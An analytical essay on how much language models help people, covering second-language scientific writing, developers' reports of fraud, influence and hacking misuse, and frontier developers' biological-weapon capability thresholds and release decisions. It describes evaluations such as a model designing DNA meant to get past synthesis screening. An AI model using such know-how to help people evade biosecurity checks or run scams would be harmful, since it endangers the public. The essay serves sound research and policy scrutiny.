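In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found only a modest link between AI use and the number of papers biomedical scientists published. They estimated the share of AI-written sentences in the introductions and discussions of about 2.06 million papers, and followed scientists who published in both 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. A rise of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with about a quarter of a paper more for first authors, who usually write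 the draft, and a third of a paper more for corresponding authors, who usually oversee the work.

Even this link may be overstated, because Liu and colleagues measured each scientist's AI use by their paper with the highest estimated share of AI-written sentences. Someone who writes five papers has more chances of a high estimate than someone who writes one, so publishing more can raise a scientist's measured AI use even if AI didn't help them publish more.

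One analysis by Kusumegi and colleagues avoids the problem that authors choose when to adopt language models. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Afterwards, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, compared with people who came through Google, and they opened more recent and less-cited papers. Adopters' reference lists changed similarly, with 11.9% more citations of books. These results suggest that models help people find literature, which is help with knowledge rather than with English. However, the chatbot may also have changed the kinds of questions people used Bing for.

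### How scientific prose changed

Other studies examine the writing itself. They have the same difficulty identifying who uses AI and who writes English as a second language, but they approach the problem in different ways.

Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science*, studied 5.65 million articles with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They counted an article as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained a word such as "delve" or "intricate" whose use had at least quadrupled in that field since 2021. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, had GPT-4o guess from the authors' names whether 1.25 million arXiv abstracts were by native English speakers. They then compared the writing after ChatGPT's release with a forecast from earlier trends, without trying to identify AI use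 in individual papers.

Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, also did not use AI detection. They measured 109,393 articles from 2019 to 2025 in one journal, *PLOS ONE*, and grouped them by the country of the first author's institution. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* also groups abstracts by country and measures how easy they are to read.

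The writing changed more among authors classed as non-native speakers or working in non-English-speaking countries:

| Study | Measure | Native speakers or English-speaking countries | Non-native speakers or other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Share of AI-written sentences, before and after ChatGPT | 5.7% to 17.1% | 3.8% to 19.3% |
| Dalaman and colleagues | Variety of words, in standard deviations | +0.07 (not clearly above zero) | +0.20 |
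| Dalaman and colleagues | Reading difficulty, in US school grades | +0.56 | +0.88 |
| Ben-Zion and colleagues | Length of articles, 2022 to 2025 | +5.3% | +8.9% |
| *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* | Ease of reading, points per month after October 2023 | −0.095 | −0.304 |

(The detector used by Liu and colleagues found 4% to 6% AI-written sentences even before ChatGPT, when the true share must have been close to zero. The increases are therefore more meaningful than the levels.)

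These studies use different measures, so their agreement is good evidence that something changed after ChatGPT appeared, and changed more for second-language writers. The evidence would be stronger if their collections of papers didn't overlap. Most of the studies also infer a writer's native language from a name or an institution. A Chinese physicist in Boston counts as a native speaker if researchers go by institution, but may count as a non-native speaker if they go by name. Random errors like this make the groups look more alike, so the true differences may be larger.

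*Large language models reshape the language of science* supports a causal explanation with an experiment in which several models polished abstracts that Chinese authors had written in 2020. The polished versions had longer words and simpler sentences, the same changes that appeared in published abstracts in 2024. Abstracts by English authors changed in the same direction. Models can therefore produce the shift seen in the records, but the experiment can't show how many authors used them.

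The studies disagree about whether second-language writers now use a wider range of words. Dalaman and colleagues found that the gap in variety had closed by November 2024, but *Large language models reshape the language of science* found no significant change for Chinese authors relative to English ones. One likely reason is that the studies measured variety differently. Dalaman and colleagues mainly divided the number of different words by the total number of words, which tends to give longer texts lower scores, while the other study used a measure designed to reduce the influence of length. However, Dalaman and colleagues got similar results with a second measure that depends less on length. Their study also lacks a control group, so the result depends on how well they forecast what would have happened without ChatGPT.

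The term "convergence" can also be misleading. By late 2024, abstracts by non-native speakers were the hardest to read of any group in Dalaman and colleagues' data, so they had become harder to read than native speakers' abstracts, not just equally hard. In ophthalmology, abstracts from non-English-speaking countries had been 3.2 points easier to read, but their readability was declining faster. At the measured difference in monthly decline, that advantage would disappear in about 15 months.

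Filimonovic and colleagues measured convergence more directly, by comparing each article with American articles from the same field and year. They used a language model trained on scientific text to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were. Relative to other articles, AI-assisted ones became 0.15% more similar to American writing by 2023 and 0.4% by 2024. The average similarity was 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the change in 2024 was a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. When they used a stricter rule that required two telltale words to identify an article as AI-assisted, the increase was smaller and didn't appear until 2024.

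The increase was largest in teams from a single country, in countries whose languages are far from English, and in teams without a co-author from an English-speaking country. These are the groups we would expect help with English to matter to most. The increase was also larger in lower-impact journals, whose authors may have less access to professional editing.

Filimonovic and colleagues point out that a paper can resemble American prose more closely without the science being better. The writing isn't necessarily better either, because copying American authors' bad habits also raises the similarity score. The score also partly reflects a paper's topic. None of these measures shows whether readers understood the papers better, and longer words may well make them harder for people outside the field.

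Ben-Zion and colleagues also found changes in co-authorship. Between 2022 and 2025, the average team led by an author in a non-English-speaking country shrank from 6.54 people to 6.06, while the average for teams led from English-speaking countries stayed at 6.61. Among papers led from non-English-speaking countries, the share with a co-author in an English-speaking country fell from 17.8% in 2019 to 12.2% in 2025, a drop of 31%. The paper gives this drop as 36%, which is the fall in the odds.

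One explanation is that some co-authors were included partly to fix the English, which a model now does. If so, part of the uplift replaces help that people already had, and the baseline for a scientist without AI should include a colleague who writes good English. But Asian first authors also wrote a larger share of the first group's papers, rising from about half in 2022 to nearly two thirds in 2025. If Asian teams are smaller, this shift would lower the average team size even if no team changed. It is a weaker explanation for the loss of English-speaking co-authors, which happened in every region. Political tension could also have reduced collaboration, especially between China and the United States.

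### Fluency as a signal

Readers often treat good prose as a sign of good research. In an experiment by Feld and colleagues, economists judged papers more favourably after language editing. Prose can be a useful sign because writing well takes effort, and authors who take care over their sentences may also take care over their data.

Polished prose was never a fair sign of a careful author, because it also partly reflected whether she had grown up with English or could pay an editor. *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* cites findings that second-language researchers spend 30% to 51% more time writing a paper in English. In a survey of early-career researchers in Colombia, 59% had paid for editing, and a premium edit cost nearly half of their average salary.

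Kusumegi and colleagues used preprints posted since 2023 to test whether complex writing is still a clue to a paper's quality. They measured complexity with a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024.

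If models only made polished prose available to everyone, we would expect the link between prose and quality to disappear, not reverse. The link may have reversed because complexity partly measures how much of a paper the model wrote. Careful authors may have cut the model's long words, while hurried authors left them in. Reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked it down, in which case the lower scores partly reflect their attitude to AI. The results don't separate these explanations. Complexity is also not quite the same as fluency, since a fluent writer can choose to write simply.

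A calculation shows what happens when a clue loses its value. Let q be the share of papers that are strong, a the share of strong papers with polished prose, and b the share of weak papers with polished prose. The chance that a polished paper is strong is

P(strong | polished) = q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·b)

Suppose half of all papers are strong, and the other two shares rise when everyone gets a model:

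| Invented numbers | Strong papers with polished prose | Weak papers with polished prose | Chance that a polished paper is strong | Chance that a rough paper is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before models | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Everyone has a model | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

If researchers gave a language model to only a few authors with rough prose, editors would judge polished papers as they did before. They would rate those authors' papers as 73% likely to be strong, up 51 percentage points from 22%. If everyone had a model and editors adjusted, the rating for the same authors would rise only to 51%, a gain of 29 points. The rating for authors who already wrote well would fall by 22 points, even if they never used a model.

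A trial that randomizes individuals can't measure this loss, because it compares people with and without the tool while everyone else carries on as before. The same problem affects the trial by van Inwegen and colleagues, in which a writing tool helped jobseekers. If every applicant had the tool, employers might give less weight to good writing, and the number of jobs would still be limited. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to give the tool to everyone in some markets and nobody in others.

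Second-language authors with strong research benefit when editors stop treating rough English as a sign of weak work. But editors now have more papers to choose from, and Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation or institution, which could put many of the same researchers at a disadvantage again.

### Machine translation and trade

Trade records are a cleaner test of language help, because a translation system doesn't advise sellers on what to sell. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu studied a translation system that eBay introduced in 2014. It helped buyers in Spanish-speaking Latin America search American listings and read their titles in Spanish.

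eBay chose when to introduce the system, so individual buyers and sellers couldn't time their own adoption as scientists can. The researchers compared American exports through eBay to these countries with American exports to other countries, before and after the change. They estimated that the system raised exports by 10.9%. An earlier version of the paper had put the increase at 17.5%, so the size depends on how they did the analysis.

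This is an effect on a whole group of buyers rather than on a few people with a special tool, so it is closer to what happens when everyone gets access. It still doesn't show the net benefit to everyone, since some buyers may have bought from an American seller instead of a local one. Titles are also short, and a buyer who can read one in Spanish may still need help to argue about a refund. A chatbot could provide that help, but the 2014 system could not.

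### Adoption by country and language

Scientists seem to use language models for writing most where English is the greatest obstacle. Filimonovic and colleagues found that the share of AI-assisted articles in 2024 was relatively high in India, South Korea and parts of the Middle East, and low in most of Europe and North America. In all four broad fields of science they examined, the share was higher in countries whose languages are further from English.

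Liu and colleagues, using a different detector, also found that the share of AI-written sentences tended to increase more in papers from countries with lower English proficiency. The rank correlation between proficiency and the increase was −0.65. From 2021–2022 to 2023–2024, the average share rose by 3.5 percentage points in papers from the Netherlands, which ranks first among non-English-speaking countries in the proficiency index they used, and by 10.2 points in papers from China, which ranks 91st.

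Barriers other than language seem to matter too. In English-speaking countries, the increase was larger among scientists with fewer publications and citations, and among those early in their careers. Among first authors in other countries, these differences were small or absent, perhaps because drafting a paper in English is hard for established scientists too. In both groups of countries, the increase was smaller for papers from top-ranked institutions. Scientists who had previously published AI research increased their use by about 1 percentage point more than others because they were familiar with the technology.

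These figures cover the use of models to write English, not the use of AI in general. If an American scientist uses a model every day to write code, her abstract will show no sign of it, whereas a model's translation of a Korean scientist's whole draft is easy to detect. Light proofreading often goes undetected as well. The geographic pattern of detected use may therefore differ considerably from that of total use.

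The records also leave out people who never finished a paper in English. Some of them may have no access to a good model, or may speak a language that models handle badly. In *PLOS ONE*, articles with first authors in Africa grew the most in length, by 14.8% between 2022 and 2025. These articles were also the shortest to begin with, and a group that starts at an extreme often moves towards the average anyway.

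Most of this evidence ends in 2024, before the strongest current models appeared. The *PLOS ONE* records run through most of 2025, and average article length didn't change significantly between 2024 and 2025. Articles in that journal may have stopped getting longer, though scientists could still be increasingly using models in ways that don't affect word counts.

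## What developers report about misuse

Most of what we know about how swindlers and propagandists use language models comes from the companies that run the models and can see the conversations. This is because these users leave much less for outside researchers to analyse than scientists, who publish the papers they write with a model. The companies ban accounts that break their rules, then describe some of the cases in *misuse reports*. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

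A misuse report can show that people misuse a model in a particular way and what help they asked it for. Investigators sometimes find the model's text on public websites, which confirms that somebody used the text. The reports cover real criminals and propagandists, whom trials can't recruit.

Misuse reports can't show how common a use is. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Larger collections are also selective. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or the company's investigators had found each one, so the analysis leaves out anyone who escaped both.

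Help with language is probably underrepresented in developers' misuse reports, because a request for a translation looks innocent. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 scammers use a model only to translate and 500 use it to write malware. If the developer catches 1% of the translators and 20% of the malware writers, it bans 100 accounts in each group. The two uses then look equally common, although translation is 20 times as common.

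The other gap is the lack of a baseline. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But a chat log doesn't show what the same person would have done without the model.

The closest thing to such a record is a case in which someone was denied help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead anyway.

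Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a similar case. The company banned accounts belonging to a North Korean hacking campaign before they had sent any requests, but the campaign still went on to compromise more than 140 victims. Neither group needed that particular company's model, but both may have used another one, so these cases don't show what the groups could have done without any AI.

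### North Korean remote workers

In the best-known case in Anthropic's August 2025 report, North Koreans took remote programming jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. Their salaries were meant to fund the country's weapons programmes. The workers used Claude to invent work histories, tailor applications and prepare for interviews. Once hired, they used it to do the programming and write to colleagues.

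Anthropic claims that North Korean workers who can't write basic code or communicate professionally in English are now passing technical interviews and keeping full-time engineering jobs. Earlier workers had trained for years at the country's universities, which limited how many the regime could send. In Anthropic's view, AI has removed that limit.

In its summary of the report, Anthropic also says that the scheme began before the adoption of language models. The uplift is therefore only what models added to an existing business. To measure it, we would need to know how many jobs these workers held, or how much they earned, before and after they had models. Anthropic gives neither figure. It cites an FBI assessment that such schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it thinks each operator can now probably hold several jobs at once, but it doesn't say how many do.

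The claim that the operators lacked basic skills is an inference from their requests. Very elementary questions suggest ignorance, but heavy use alone doesn't, because skilled people delegate work too. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code.

The published examples can't settle this because they are simulated requests that Anthropic's team wrote as illustrations. The accounts may also be unrepresentative, because a North Korean worker who programs well and writes good English has less reason to ask Claude for help.

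The operators received three kinds of help:

- English. Claude wrote professional emails and technical explanations, and its replies hid how limited the operators' English was.
- Cultural knowledge. The operators looked up references that would make a false identity convincing, and asked about workplace customs. In one simulated example, a worker asks what a colleague means by a cheerful message about a picnic.
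- Technical work. Claude guided them through writing code, finding errors and understanding what an employer wanted.

Anthropic classifies 61% of the activity as building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% as scripting and general programming, 3% as server-side programming and 10% as preparing for interviews. About 90% was technical. There is no category for English or culture, so help with them must be either counted under other categories or left out. The shares also don't measure importance, since a cover letter may take one request and a year of programming may take thousands, even though the person might not have got the job without the letter.

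Which kind of help was decisive depends on what the worker could already do:

| Worker's own abilities | English help alone | Technical help alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs well, poor English | Enough | Not enough | Enough |
| Good English, can't program | Not enough | Enough | Enough |
| Poor English, can't program | Not enough | Not enough | Enough |

(The table leaves out cultural knowledge, which helps to keep up a false identity but can't replace either of the other two.)

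The people Anthropic describes belong in the last row. They needed both kinds of help, so any division of the credit would be arbitrary. But trained workers used to hold these jobs without language models, so they must have coped with English somehow. If untrained people really hold the same jobs now, the technical help is probably the bigger change, because someone who can't program couldn't keep a programming job just by writing better emails.

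Even the technical help was partly language help, because the operators could describe what they wanted in ordinary words and get explanations of unfamiliar code. It is less clear how people with so little English managed any spoken part of an interview, where prepared answers are of limited use.

People have also used models other than Claude for this kind of fraud. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* lists deceptive employment schemes among its ten cases.

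### Translation in fraud

Language help is easier to isolate in a scam that consists mostly of messages. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes people, very likely in Cambodia, who posed as American law firms and offered to recover money for victims of earlier frauds. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets, and sometimes asked for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. The model helped them with both the foreign language and the professional register.

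A second scam from Cambodia targeted Indonesian men looking for romance. A chatbot posing as a receptionist handled the first contact, and people using ChatGPT took over later. The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and workers who already spoke the victims' language, Indonesian. An experiment that only compares how readers respond to different messages would not measure the benefit of this internal translation.

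It is hard to tell how much money either scam made, because OpenAI's main evidence is what the scammers typed. Those messages suggest that the romance scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. The company thinks targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports a similar pattern among government-backed hackers. An Iranian group known as APT42 used the Gemini model to translate into and out of local languages and to understand unfamiliar phrases. Google argues that models lower the barrier for non-native speakers by removing the poor grammar and awkward phrasing that readers use to spot phishing.

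That is a reasonable expectation, but Google doesn't compare how often fluent and clumsy messages succeed, and the phishing experiments found little sign that mistakes put readers off. Google also points out that a model can keep up a believable conversation over many messages, which those experiments didn't test.

### Influence campaigns in many languages

Covert political campaigns often need to write in languages their staff don't speak well. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English. One of them also asked for text in Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. Anthropic found Iranian state-aligned operations that worked in six languages and planned to work in twenty.

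Other campaigns needed no foreign language. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali for a Bangladeshi audience. This person presumably knew Bengali, so Claude mainly helped them produce more. It may also have helped with plain wording, because the stories had to be simple enough for villagers to follow.

A Russian operation allows a rough comparison between a chatbot and older translation software. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes people who promoted a supposed research institute in Israel and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. But the institute's website, whose articles didn't come from OpenAI's models, called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call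 it the traffic-light coalition. OpenAI concludes that the phrase was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language.

This shows that clumsy translation can still expose an operation to investigators in 2026. It doesn't show that ordinary readers noticed or cared, and most of the fluent posts got few views too.

The best evidence on whether a post's text affects its reach comes from a different Russian network. One of its members had ChatGPT write seven short posts in response to a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most viewed post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Since the same model wrote all the posts in response to the same request, differences in the quality of the English can hardly explain a more than 2,600-fold gap in views.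 OpenAI concludes that the account's popularity was probably the main factor.

But this comparison can't be used to measure how much fluency helps, because all six posts were presumably fluent. For that, the network would have had to post some clumsy English from equally popular accounts.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate campaigns on the *Breakout Scale*, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far material spreads between platforms and into the mainstream media. A campaign in Argentina that translated Russian articles into local Spanish reached the low end of category 4 because regional news sites published some of its articles, though its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, or how far the campaign would have spread with a human translator.

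### New ability or more speed

Developers disagree less about what the language help consists of than about how much it matters:

| Developer and date | Help with language | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Translation and more natural phishing messages | Lower barrier for non-native speakers, but no breakthrough capabilities |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Translation of scam messages, posts in several languages | Use of AI-written content apparently not decisive |
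| OpenAI, June 2026 | Comments in English, Italian, Japanese and Chinese | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | English and German posts by Russian speakers | A supporting tool with limited immediate impact |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Iranian propaganda and planning in six languages | Work that would otherwise need a fully staffed office |

Google's two judgements in the first row are compatible because they use different baselines. "No breakthrough" compares hackers who have AI with what the most capable groups could already do, while "lower barrier" compares a person with AI to the same person without it. A state agency with its own translators mostly gains speed from a model, but a scammer who can't write a convincing sentence in English gains an ability, even though millions of other people already have it.

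IT Brew (2025) reported in October that OpenAI had seen no evidence of attackers using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities. That is reassuring about new kinds of attack, but it does not show whether more people can now carry out existing kinds.

Developers' assessments of hacking itself have become more worrying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malicious software. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first case in which Google believes a criminal group used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. But the 2026 edition still counts adapting propaganda to a local language among "common productivity tasks".

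Anthropic reports that individuals have sustained hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Some of these people gave the model a general goal in ordinary words and may not have understood the systems they broke into. Most of the gain comes from automation rather than language, because the model also carried out the hacking.

All these judgements come from companies reporting on their own products. A developer may want its safeguards to look effective or its models to look powerful. Outsiders can't check the conversations, only public traces such as posts and websites, which is one reason the evidence on influence campaigns is stronger than the evidence on how much a fraudster earned.

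### Countries with a language barrier

If models help foreigners write convincing messages, fraud should grow most in countries whose language few foreigners could write before. Japan is the usual example. Misuse reports can't show whether this has happened, because they describe the accounts a developer banned rather than the victims in each country.

The reports contain one small piece of evidence about Japanese. The campaign against Takaichi used a hashtag meaning roughly "right-wing symbiont", and in November 2025 OpenAI found accounts using a more idiomatic version with the same meaning. The operators may have made a visible mistake, even though capable models were widely available, and corrected it within weeks. Almost nobody engaged with the posts under either version. OpenAI's models don't appear to have written the posts, so we don't know whether AI caused the mistake, corrected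 it or had nothing to do with it.

National fraud statistics would be a better test, but they are easy to misread. Take two countries with invented figures for reported online fraud:

| Reports per 1,000 adults (invented) | Before chatbots | After chatbots | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking country | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Country with a language barrier | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

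Fraud tripled in the second country and grew by only half in the first, which suggests that the language barrier fell. In absolute terms, however, fraud rose more in the first country, which suggests the opposite.

Even a clear relative rise could have other causes. More people may have started to bank and shop online, or the police may have made fraud easier to report. Criminals may have moved on from countries where banks and customers had become more careful. Ready-made fraud kits can include text that a native speaker wrote, and translation software had been improving for years before chatbots appeared. Gangs can also hire people who speak the language, as the one targeting Indonesian men did.

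Timing can rule out some of these explanations. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it can't have caused a rise that began earlier. Researchers could also compare types of fraud within one country. If models lowered the language barrier, frauds that require long conversations should have grown faster than frauds that require almost no writing, such as the use of stolen card numbers. To see whether the language improved, native speakers could rate scam messages from different years without knowing the dates.

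However, hiring native speakers would produce the same pattern. Investigators would need to know how the criminals wrote their messages to tell the two apart. Developers' chat logs can help show this, at least for the criminals the developers catch.

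## How developers and governments turn the evidence into decisions

Misuse reports describe what people have already done with a model, but before a release, a developer has to judge what people could do with it. Several of the largest developers have published frameworks for this based on *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. Most of the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons describe some kind of uplift.

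### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. The second, CB-2, is about new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

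The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
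| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |
| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | Actors with low to medium resources | No date given | Enough to add expected harm at severe scale |

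None of these definitions sets a numerical threshold. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues produced a pooled estimate that models multiplied novices' success on a typical task by 1.42. Even if that figure were exact, the definitions would not settle whether it counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to evaluations chosen in advance, because fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and because its best tests change often. These are good reasons, but the change also allows a developer to decide what a result means after seeing it. Researchers choose a trial's main outcome in advance to help prevent this.

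Fixing the baseline at a past date, such as 2021, stops small increases from adding up unnoticed, but researchers can't recreate that year's conditions for a control group. Participants have since learned from chatbots, and the web pages they search may include text that models wrote. As the date recedes, developers have to estimate more of the baseline instead of measuring it.

CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a leading specialist, not on how much it increases the chance of success. Suppose that a well-funded team has a 5% chance of success alone, 40% with a leading specialist, and 20% with a model instead of the specialist (all invented numbers). The model quadruples the team's chance but doesn't replace the specialist, so it arguably falls short of the threshold. A model can therefore give dangerous people a large uplift without reaching CB-2.

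### The decision on Mythos 5

Anthropic faced roughly this situation in June 2026, when it released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5, for general use with strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with limited access. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also concluded that the model didn't cross the CB-2 threshold, though it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

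The decision on CB-1 was easier. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic also used two long tasks in which a model plans how to obtain a virus. It had set 0.80 as a notable score, and Mythos 5 got 0.77 on one task and 0.91 on the other. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the grading scheme rewarded. In another test, the model had to design DNA that would get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5 produced workable designs for 2 of 10 viruses, while the lower of two concern levels required all 10.

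These mixed results didn't determine Anthropic's decision. Anthropic would have treated the model as CB-1 unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary, because it hadn't ruled out CB-1 for earlier models and expert testers had found this model strong.

For CB-2, the evidence came from a mixture of automated tests and small exercises with people:

- In an RNA design task that 57 skilled people had also done, Mythos 5 scored above the 75th percentile of the human participants at designing sequences and above the 90th at predicting their properties.
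- In another test, models predicted which modified virus shells would assemble correctly. Mythos 5 did best, and unlike the other models it stayed accurate when given misleading training data.
- Seven PhD chemists planned a new chemical agent with the model, and three did so with only the internet.
- Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, worked out a catastrophic biological scenario.
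- Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered plant disease.
- Specialists in biological and chemical defence questioned the model and rated its help.

Anthropic considers the crop exercise the strongest piece of evidence that the model might have reached CB-2. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than every specialist team. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

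The company suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every team used the model, and the generalists might have done just as well without it if specialist knowledge helped little with the task. With only three teams on each side, the specialists could also still be better on average. The 72.5 days are an estimate by people who read the plans.

The other human exercises have similar limits. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the chemists who had only the internet, but there were only three chemists in that group, so one unusually weak chemist could have skewed the comparison. The five scenario teams rated their own uplift as moderate to high rather than measuring it against a control group.

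Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 mainly because it rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new and because its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it often noticed a scientific flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway. Every plan from the five scenario teams had critical gaps when examined closely. The company also gave less weight to impressive test results because models tend to do worse in real work, and because getting the best out of them still took a lot of expertise.

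These are reasonable grounds for saying that the model couldn't replace a top specialist, but weaker grounds for saying that a team with the model would fail. Anthropic couldn't test any of the designs in a laboratory, so they might work better or worse than the reviewers thought.

Anthropic (2026) also revised the threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the release. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. Assistance is easier to show than substitution, and Anthropic's finding about expert teams sounds a lot like assistance. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, which also depended on how destructive the weapon could be. But a revision so close to a borderline decision makes it harder for outsiders to trust the result.

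The formal answer had a limited effect on safeguards. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to a wider set of uses. It did much the same for Fable 5, adding filters that block advanced biology requests and pass them to a weaker model. But because of the formal answer, Anthropic did not have to say whether it met the standard it recommends to the industry for models above CB-2. Under that standard, a developer needs a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers couldn't gain access to the model's abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined state could have a significant chance of doing so, for example by stealing the model.

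### Later models

Anthropic has reached the same conclusion for each leading model since. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Later that month it treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

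This reasoning is efficient, but it makes each decision depend on the previous one. If the judgement about Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the judgement about Opus 5.5 probably is too. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the original judgement for relying on so few people. Some of the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

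The newest decision, from November 2026, concerns Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of two new exercises with 16 participants each. In one, 13 participants believed they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 did. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. The blogger agrees but asks what result would have led to the opposite decision.

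Graders estimated that the plans made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 72.5 for Mythos 5 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Because the exercises used different problems, these estimates can't show that Mythos 5.2 is a fifth as useful as Mythos 5, or whether models are getting closer to the threshold. Giving every model the same problem would make the estimates easier to compare, but the problem would have to stay secret.

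### Which way doubt should count

In July 2025, OpenAI made a more openly precautionary decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer. It treated the system as High for biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

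The company had little direct evidence about novices either way. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), from the same month, compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with a trial. It apparently didn't count OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

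OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices and known threats, so it corresponds to Anthropic's CB-1, where Anthropic is just as cautious as OpenAI. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passes CB-1, so it assumes that the model does. Anthropic was also unsure about CB-2, but it decided that the model was below that threshold. The definitions of the two thresholds don't explain why the same kind of doubt led to opposite classifications.

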